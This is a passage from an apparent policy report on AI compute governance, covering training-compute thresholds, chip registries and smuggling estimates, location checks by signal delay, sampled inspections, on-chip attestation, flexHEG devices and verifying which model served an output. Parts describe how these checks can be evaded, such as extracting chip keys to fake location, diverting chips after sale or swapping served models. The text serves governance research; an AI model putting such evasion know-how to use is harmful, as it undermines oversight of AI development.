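*Distillation.* A developer can use relatively little compute to train a small model to imitate a larger one and gain much of its ability. Suppose the small model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a parent model with a trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU total is then 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold even if training the parent took 50 times as much.

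It is reasonable to leave the parent out, because counting it would pull in many small models that are nowhere near the frontier. Usually the parent will have crossed the threshold itself, so the regulator knows about it. The regulator is less certain to know about a parent that the developer keeps in-house, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

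The AI researcher Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. According to Ansari's summary, she considers them shortsighted because they leave out gains made at inference and depend on a stable relationship between training compute and risk, which the evidence does not support. On this view, an arbitrary threshold can burden harmless projects and reassure officials about dangerous ones.

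Defenders of thresholds, including the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, want to use compute as an initial filter and leave decisions about safeguards to closer examination. Compute also has a practical advantage over test scores because, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) stresses, it is an objective, measurable input, which lets governments act before a dangerous ability appears.

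*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that thresholds keep the regulatory burden low. It argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, while everyone below the threshold avoids the extra duties. This argument still works for a threshold close to the largest runs, but it has become weaker for the EU threshold, which dozens of models exceed.

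The usefulness of a compute threshold depends largely on how closely training compute tracks ability. When Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their abilities, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. That is small next to the fiftyfold range of compute among the models, which suggests a real relationship. But Epoch AI compared only models with similar algorithmic efficiency, and would not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1 because their heavy use of inference might break the pattern. Compute is a reasonable guide to ability among models built with similar methods in the same period, but a poor one across different methods or several years.

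Hooker's criticism is therefore strong against using a fixed threshold as the entire regulatory system, but much weaker against a threshold that a regulator updates regularly and uses only to decide whom to question. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful pre-screen that cannot stand alone.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to change the threshold, which the AI Act lets the Commission do as technology develops, without a new law. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure by July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but by April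 the Commission had not committed to a change.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the risk. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models grow. But the knowledge needed to make a known biological weapon stays the same. As algorithms improve, a model can supply that knowledge with less training compute, so a threshold for this risk should fall.

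Regulators could also add a trigger based on capabilities, such as a benchmark score. The European Commission says it may consider benchmarks in future when deciding which models are general-purpose. Such a trigger would catch distilled models and those that gain most from extra inference. However, the results arrive after much of the compute has been used, and the tests have all the weaknesses of capability evaluations. If a high score brings legal duties, a developer also has a reason to put less effort into eliciting its model's abilities. It is safer to use capability results to add models to the regulated group than to let developers out of it.

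Regulators can also apply thresholds to the company instead of the model. Brundage and colleagues discuss triggers based on revenue or spending, and want these thresholds to be easy to change. A company-level rule can cover a developer's internal models, distilled models and heavy use of inference together, and it does not require anyone to decide where one training run ends and the next begins. But a small or new company may build something dangerous before it earns much.

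A law's coverage also depends on whether developers must meet all of its triggers or just one. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test, which spares small companies but leaves them less closely watched. A law that required only one of the two would cover more dangerous projects, but also more harmless ones.

All these rules rely heavily on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported compute figure is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Inspectors could test a declared figure by re-running parts of the training, but they would need to know where the chips are before they could find an undeclared run.

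## Keeping track of AI chips and data centres

A verifier can look for undeclared training by tracking data centres or the AI chips inside them. In the *Summary* of its research on treaties, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres are not used to train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

### From the factory to disposal

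A registry would give each chip an entry when it leaves the factory and update the entry whenever the chip changes hands. Companies already keep some of these records for their own purposes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud providers' billing systems show what kinds of chips a customer used and for how long.

| Stage | What a registry could record | How the record can fail |
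|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Number of working chips from each factory | Miscounts; factories outside the scheme |
| Assembly | Serial numbers of each chip and its server | Repairs that move chips between servers |
| Sale and export | Buyer, destination and customs declaration | A buyer acting for someone else |
| Transfer | New owner and new site | Unreported resale |
| Cloud rental | Customer, number of chips and hours used | Customers who split work between providers |
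| Disposal | Serial numbers of destroyed chips | Chips reported as scrapped but still in use |

With complete records, a verifier could compare the totals:

unaccounted for = made − (installed + stored or in transit + destroyed)

Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and international inspectors regularly check these accounts on site, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Chips are easier to count than uranium because each one can carry its own serial number. But if factories made 10 million chips a year and the production count was 1% too low, 100,000 chips could go missing without the accounts showing a discrepancy.

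TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so an arrangement with that one company could put most new chips on record from the start. Chips sold before the registry began would still have to be found, and the registry would miss chips from factories that did not take part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period when production is concentrated enough for this approach is getting shorter.

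### Where chips have left the record

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling cases show where tracking fails. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate amounts to about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

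Other estimates are similar but very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled part of its method on the CNAS study.

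Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled to China in two ways. First, it collected indictments and press reports, which alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. It discounted these for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled the result up for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

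The export-side figure depends heavily on an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI used a central value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25% and a million at 10%.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending servers on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. There may be an innocent explanation for the other 50,000 or so, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

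In both cases, the suspected gap arose after the sale, when a buyer or middleman had the chips. An accurate production count would not have prevented this, so a registry needs its strongest checks on transfers and on what is actually in the data centre.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can help to confirm its own location over the internet. A server at a known place sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so:

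maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Over fibre, a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the server, while a chip 2,500 km away would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. Radio signals in air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a very cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100.

Timing a chip's replies to a server gives only an upper limit on the distance between them. Indirect cables and busy network equipment add delay, so a chip 50 km away may appear to be several hundred kilometres away. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that somebody has moved it. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. Even so, measurements from a server near a border may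 not show which country a chip is in.

A quick reply proves only that a device holding the chip's secret key is nearby. MIRI warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location. Better protection for the key depends on security features in the chip. The check also cannot show who is using the chip remotely.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country the chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Customers choose whether to install the software, and a smuggler has no reason to do so.

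The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supports the requirements, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

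Other evidence suggests that basic tracking works. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the requirements, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Alphabet uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Country-level checks therefore look feasible against ordinary smugglers. The association's doubts apply more strongly to a worldwide system that has to withstand a determined state.

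### The Chip Security Act and related export rules

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose location signals or settle for on-site inspections.

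Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random or short-notice ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is sound, because the wording permits surprise visits but does not require them. Much would depend on how the Commerce Department applied it.

The Act was close to becoming law on 9 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists it as one of three chip laws in the negotiated text of the annual US defence bill, which still had to pass both chambers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century.

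Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill's text, released on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips. A former White House official told them that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Another part of the bill would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which could help keep production concentrated.

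The rules in force at the time were looser. The US government allowed sales of previous-generation H200 chips to China case by case. Chinese customers could generally rent chips in other countries, subject to checks on the user and the purpose. In June, two lawmakers proposed a Cloud Security Act to address such rentals, but it would only allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse, not require them to, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

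### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can also visit a data centre and look for the chips. They don't have to check every one. They can pick serial numbers at random from the registry and ask the operator to show them those chips. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* of them, then:

P(finding a gap) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing chip. The total number of chips hardly affects the sample needed, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. If only 0.1% are missing, which is 1,000 chips out of a million, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

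The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently. Since H100s come in eight-chip systems, a smuggler would probably take whole systems. If inspectors checked all eight chips in each of 38 systems, they would examine 304 chips but have only about a 32% chance of finding a 1% gap. Checking one chip in each of 300 systems would give them a much better chance.

A chip may be missing because it broke or a clerk made a mistake, so a missing chip does not prove smuggling. If an honest operator's records were wrong for 0.5% of its chips, a sample of 300 would contain at least one discrepancy 78% of the time. Inspectors therefore have to compare the number of discrepancies with the number expected from ordinary errors.

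Random checks can easily detect large diversions. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had really left its sites, inspectors who asked to see ten chips at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. But they would have needed a full list of serial numbers and the right to enter every site unannounced.

Sampling from a registry cannot reveal chips that were never on it. Inspectors at a declared site can look for unregistered chips by choosing chips from the racks and looking up their serial numbers, but finding chips at undeclared sites requires other methods.

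### Looking for undeclared data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews several methods that a country can use without the suspected state's permission.

Satellites can photograph a site's construction and its cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can pick up the heat the chips give off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. But an image of a large, hot building does not show whether there are AI chips inside.

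Power use is a good clue to a data centre's size. At the rate given earlier for H100s, 100,000 chips need more than 125 megawatts before cooling, which is difficult to hide from anyone with access to electricity grid data. A thousand chips need only about 1.3 megawatts, and training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts. Power data alone also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

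Customs and bank records may reveal that a country has bought far more chips than its declared sites need. These records are most useful when a country imports its chips and much less useful when it makes its own.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't, such as what a building contains and why it was built. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering them rewards and legal protection, citing a US programme that pays people who report financial violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. A secretive state could stop its employees from contacting inspectors, so regular face-to-face interviews might be necessary.

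There is little data on how often these methods would succeed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The 25% detection rate in the smuggling estimate is the closest available figure for hidden chips, but it is an assumption about smugglers, not states.

Using several methods should improve the chance of finding a hidden site. If three methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a site within a year, and their failures were unrelated, together they would have a 66% chance. In practice the failures would often be related, because an owner who hid a site from satellites would probably try to hide its power supply and staff too. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring AI compute that do not depend on another state's cooperation.

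### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international effort to pace AI development (*How to pace the US frontier*). Under the plan, the United States and China would together track 98.5% of AI chips, leaving 1.5% untracked. They would do this mostly by keeping chips in audited data centres (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026).

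In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If 1.5% were untracked, that would be three million. In one branch, a secret project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total.

This is a small share but a lot of computing power. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days and match the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for Grok 4, in about a month. The AI Futures Project argues that the secret project would still progress slowly, because declared AI research in the scenario uses about 200 times as much compute. That is a good reason to doubt that a cheat would overtake everyone else, but a weaker reason to discount dangers that depend on reaching a fixed level of ability, such as help with a known biological weapon, because a project can reach that level while remaining far behind the leaders.

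The estimates are based on assumptions about a future agreement, not on tests of a working system. The plan assumes that engineers could develop the necessary verification technology in one to two years, and that untrackable compute would take about ten years to become feasible. It also needs both governments to control the supply of chips.

Past smuggling gives some idea of how hard the 98.5% figure would be to reach. Smuggled chips alone made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, twice the share that the plan leaves untracked. However, the same chips would be only 0.3% of the 2029 total in the scenario, and China could declare them under a joint agreement, since Chinese records may include them even though American records don't. The 98.5% figure is plausible if both governments declare what they have. If either wants to keep a hidden reserve, the figure depends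 on methods for finding undeclared sites, and nobody knows how often those methods succeed.

### Privacy, cost and sovereignty

Records of cloud customers could reveal a company's plans to its rivals or its government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issue warnings only as the total approaches a regulatory threshold. This would protect most customers' privacy, but a customer who split the work between several providers could stay below the threshold at each.

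Nvidia has objected to building remote access or control into its chips. Taipei Times (2025) quotes the company as saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because any hidden way in is a vulnerability. This is a strong argument against a secret switch that could turn chips off, but a weaker one against a published feature that only answers location requests. Even so, any added software can have flaws, and buyers may reasonably worry that the location feature will lead to an off switch. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect.

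The cost of tracking chips depends on the method. Location software is probably cheap to run on each chip, but officials have to investigate the chips that fail the check. If five million exported chips reported monthly and 0.1% of them failed for innocent reasons, officials would have 5,000 cases to follow up every month. Inspections require trained staff and travel, though inspectors need to examine only a small sample of the chips.

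Sovereignty is the hardest objection to meet. A registry of a country's data centres would help foreign spies and, in a war, anyone choosing targets. Under the US proposals, American rules would also govern chips that foreign companies own and keep in their own countries. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three US chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Other governments would more easily accept a joint registry with equal inspection rights, but the United States would then have to open its own data centres to foreign inspectors.

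## Security features built into AI chips

Registries and inspections can help establish where a chip is, but finding out what it is doing requires other evidence. The chip itself could provide some of that evidence, because several current AI chips can sign a statement about the software they have loaded. Researchers have also proposed chips that count their own operations, stop working without a valid licence or cannot join a large cluster.

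### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation uses a secret key inside the chip to sign a report about its software. The details vary by manufacturer, but the process generally works like this:

1. The manufacturer seals a secret signing key into the chip. It also issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the secret key can create one.
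2. When the chip starts up, built-in code checks that the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, carries the manufacturer's signature. The system takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it.
3. The system combines these fingerprints into one value. After each piece it calculates new value = H(old value, fingerprint), where H is a function that turns any data into a short number. Changing, removing or reordering a piece changes the final value.
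4. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
5. The chip signs the random number together with the final value and sends both back. The prover cannot reuse an old reply, because it would contain the wrong random number.
6. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, then compares the final value with those of approved software.

A valid reply shows that a device holding a genuine chip's key loaded the approved software, but not that the software is free of bugs. The measurement describes the software at launch, so it may not change if an attacker takes control of the running program.

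The chip's reply identifies the AI model only if the approved software also fingerprints the model's weights. Even then, the verifier learns which model the chip loaded but still doesn't know whether that model is safe. Harmless updates also change the fingerprint, so the verifier needs an up-to-date list of approved versions and a way to find out what each one does.

### Confidential computing and the largest models

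Confidential computing, which evaluators have used to test hidden models, combines attestation with encryption. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested systems in which an Intel processor (CPU) encrypts the customer's part of its memory. The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPUs, and between GPUs. The GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.

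This protection can now have less overhead than it did in the 2025 auditing prototype. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed well-configured inference on Nvidia's B200 chips by about 1–3% and training on eight chips by 10–13%.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured larger losses of 13–27% on the newer B300, even though the chip's arithmetic ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the difference probably comes from software. Asad and Grunseid lost 35–39% on one setup before adjusting it, and Yin and Wang recovered 57% of one loss by changing a single setting. Both teams work for confidential-computing companies, but they published detailed measurements, including unfavourable ones.

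Model size is a bigger obstacle. In Yin and Wang's tests in May 2026, a confidential group could contain at most eight GPUs. Eight B300s had about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. A model with three trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs three terabytes for the weights alone, plus memory for the text it is processing.

The developer could split such a model between servers, but confidential mode blocks the direct route from a GPU to the network, so data must pass through the CPU at each end over a much slower encrypted path. Yin and Wang measured about 11 gigabytes a second between CPU and GPU in a standard test, compared with 55 without protection. Two GPUs in the same confidential group could exchange 510 gigabytes a second. Neither team measured a model spread over several servers, so the full slowdown is unknown. Training a leading model is harder still, because thousands of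 chips must exchange data throughout the run.

A new hardware standard could let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the systems Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. These limits apply to mid-2026 hardware, and later systems may remove them.

Attestation also leaves out some of the equipment that connects the chips. Yin and Wang note that a customer can check each GPU's security mode, but not the software that sets up the links between GPUs or the tables that route their traffic. A verifier would need other evidence to establish which chips are working together.

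### Meters, licences and limits on links

A usage meter would count the operations a chip performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. But engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they are poor protection against a dishonest owner.

A reliable count of each chip's operations would still not give the total for a training run. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The same reading could come from a chip used for three months to answer customers' questions, or from one of about 12,000 chips used to train a model the size of Llama 3.1. The meters would also have to record which chips were used for the same model and avoid counting the same computation twice.

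A licensing system would give each chip a usage allowance that runs down as the chip operates. To keep using the chip, the owner would need a new licence cryptographically signed by a regulator. One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables a piece of essential circuitry when the allowance reaches zero. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the transistor budget is tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

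A milder version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features in their processors.

Limits on chip-to-chip links would let chips work together in small authorised groups but make it hard to combine the groups for a large training run. One proposal would restrict traffic outside the group to less than one gigabyte a second. New training methods make these limits less promising because they need much less communication between chips. Startups have already used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to ten billion parameters on computers on different continents, though those models are far smaller than the leading ones. Nobody has published a limit that would prevent frontier training while leaving other large-scale computing unaffected.

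### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several of these features in one device, called a flexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could inspect everything going in and out. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

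The guarantee processor would sign records of the AI chip's work. Devices could combine their records into a single claim, such as "this model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP", without revealing the exact amount or other technical details. If sensors detected someone trying to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and the guarantee processor could no longer sign claims. The device could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

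Owners could use a flexHEG only to prove claims about their own work. Governments could instead have it enforce rules, for example by blocking large unlicensed training runs. The guarantee processor might also require a software update about every three months and stop the AI chip if the owner did not install it.

Even a perfect flexHEG could not detect how people use the results of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for weaknesses in a computer system. The work may look the same whether the user plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

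### Which mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Six appear in two categories because one version is more advanced than another, so the counts below total 26.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | 8 | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 7 | Software-based location checks, chip registries, commercial attestation |
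| Needs research and development | 8 | Usage meters, flexHEGs, off-switches, attestation that could withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | 3 | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties, link limits built into chips, politically acceptable remote shutdown |

The eight mechanisms that are usable today all work without new security features in the chips. Most features designed specifically to verify or restrict AI work still need years of research. In a companion paper on inference that uses the same scale, Ansari estimates that near-term mechanisms are roughly two to three years away, and that those needing research and development are roughly five to ten years away.

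The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. In a small check on the method, reported in the companion paper, a second person independently rated seven of that paper's 20 inference mechanisms. The two sets of ratings matched exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. The companion paper also found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms already had a commercial technical basis, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state operating the system. A mechanism can therefore be ready for use with a cooperative company but unsuitable for a treaty between rivals.

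### Trusting the manufacturer

Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys could certify a fake chip as genuine. A designer could also add a hidden flaw that makes every chip sign false reports. These risks matter more when China has to rely on Nvidia chips to check on the United States than when a US regulator checks a US company's Nvidia chips.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult for outsiders to inspect. They had to reconstruct how it worked, and they reported their security findings to Nvidia.

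Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the flexHEG design so that every party could study it. Experts from rival states could then take sample chips apart and compare them with the design, and inspectors could supervise production. The experts could choose chips at random, as in checks for missing chips, but they would still have to recognise any alteration, and sampling would not reveal a flaw in the design that all parties had approved. These measures could give rivals reason to trust each other, but they are not in place for today's commercial chips.

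### Owners with physical access

Cloud companies adopted confidential computing mainly to protect customers' data from other customers and from the operator's own software. Verification is harder because the chip's owner may be the one trying to cheat, and may have years to try to defeat its protections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an assessment by the research organisation RAND that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

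The risk of tampering depends on who owns the chip. A company trying to avoid reporting rules would probably attack the software, and properly enforced checks on signed firmware can prevent much of this. Well-funded criminals could use commercially available equipment to attack a few chips. A state could probe or modify individual chips in a specialist laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive.

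The expense of extracting keys from chips gives verifiers some protection. A key extracted from one chip lets an owner fake reports only in that chip's name. If a registry lists a different key for every chip, hiding a large training run would require many stolen keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore argues that enclosures don't have to be impossible to open, as long as opening one leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. Tampering during manufacture is a greater danger because it could affect an entire production run.

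*AViD Workshop 2026* considers signed reports from inside a hostile state's data centres unlikely to be enough on their own. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as power use.

### Replacing the installed chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop security features of this kind, and that the features would take another four years to become widespread. If work started at the beginning of 2027, they would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. The paper suggests that until sometime between 2032 and 2036, chip production might remain concentrated enough for governments to require such features, so the schedule has little or no room for delay.

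Meanwhile, companies will keep installing chips without the new security features. Even on the fastest schedule, most of the chips in the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2029 would lack them.

Modifying existing equipment could help much sooner than waiting for new chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware and software, as well as new chip designs. For example, a modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for an entire server, while seals and cameras protected the server from tampering. The seals and cameras would have to be trustworthy too. Such a retrofit could give rivals some extra confidence, but probably not enough to replace inspections.

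### Who controls the rules

A regulator that can switch off chips by refusing to renew their licences can also do so for political reasons. For countries that import their chips, this could give a foreign government control over part of their economy.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system could be seriously abused. They suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule, or using flexHEGs only for verification. They argue that a device that cannot enforce rules would give governments no new coercive power. But their proposal also makes updates compulsory. If a chip stops when its owner misses an update, whoever signs the updates can disable the chip by withholding them, even if the device otherwise only reports information.

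Requiring several signatures reduces the danger but does not remove it. Suppose five states share control. If any three can approve an update, they can impose a rule on the other two. If all five must agree, no state can have a rule forced on it, but any state can stop everyone's chips by blocking an update. Letting chips keep running under the old rules when states disagree would solve that problem, but a state could then leave the agreement and still use its chips.

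Petrie and colleagues answer part of Nvidia's objection to hidden controls by making the design public. They would also separate the self-destruct mechanism from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But a public design can still have bugs, and a mistake in a part that every AI chip must have could affect the whole world.

The US semiconductor industry complains that chip tracking is new and untested, and this complaint applies more strongly to meters and flexHEGs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype of an on-chip meter, and nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its data went through a guarantee processor. Governments therefore have a good reason to fund prototypes now, but not yet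 to make these features compulsory.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

All these features depend on signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect the signatures in AI chips.

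Forged signatures could do much more harm than one stolen key. Someone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could create certificates for chips that do not exist, without opening any enclosure. Forging a regulator's signature could let an owner renew a chip's licence indefinitely.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also wanted them to build systems that can switch cryptographic algorithms. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the NSA warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

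This warning applies especially to AI chips, because a signature algorithm built permanently into the hardware can be changed only by replacing the chip. The licensing design with thousands of security blocks has this problem, since its circuitry fixes the method of checking signatures and the regulator's public key. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, but chips already in data centres can switch only if their designs allow it.

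Old attestation records could also lose their value. Someone who broke the algorithm years later could forge reports with earlier dates, so verifiers should store their own copy of each report when they receive it.

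## Checking which model produced an output

A safety test is useful only if the public uses the model that the evaluators tested. A developer could deliberately switch models, a reseller could substitute a cheaper one, and an attacker with access to the servers could alter the answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users cannot reliably detect such changes from the answers alone. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators likewise cannot confirm that the developer is serving the model they tested.

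Models can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. When Moonshot AI compared the versions of its Kimi K2 model served by different companies, some matched the reference version only 61–72% on a rough measure of tool use. At Anthropic, a bug that blocked the most likely tokens went unnoticed for weeks, and the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

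One way to identify the model is attestation, in which the prover's chip uses a secret key to sign a report of what it has loaded. Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs check the outputs instead, so they do not depend on that key. All three methods need an agreed record of the correct weights.

### Committing to the weights

That record is a cryptographic commitment. The prover runs its weights through a hash function, which turns any data into a short number, and publishes the result as a fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint, so the prover cannot later claim to have committed to different weights. Evaluators put the fingerprint in their report, and a verifier checks later outputs against it.

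Tinfoil's customers can already use such commitments through Modelwrap, a system the company described in February 2026. Tinfoil publishes a commitment to a model's weights and ties it to the server that runs the model, and the customer's software checks the link with every request. Tinfoil runs its models in secure enclaves, so customers still have to trust the hardware.

The commitment has to cover the exact version in use. Providers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, for example with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. The quantised weights have a different fingerprint, and the model may behave slightly differently. A regulator therefore needs the evaluators to test the quantised version, or has to decide that their results for the original also apply to it. The same is true after every update to the weights.

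### Recomputing a sample of answers

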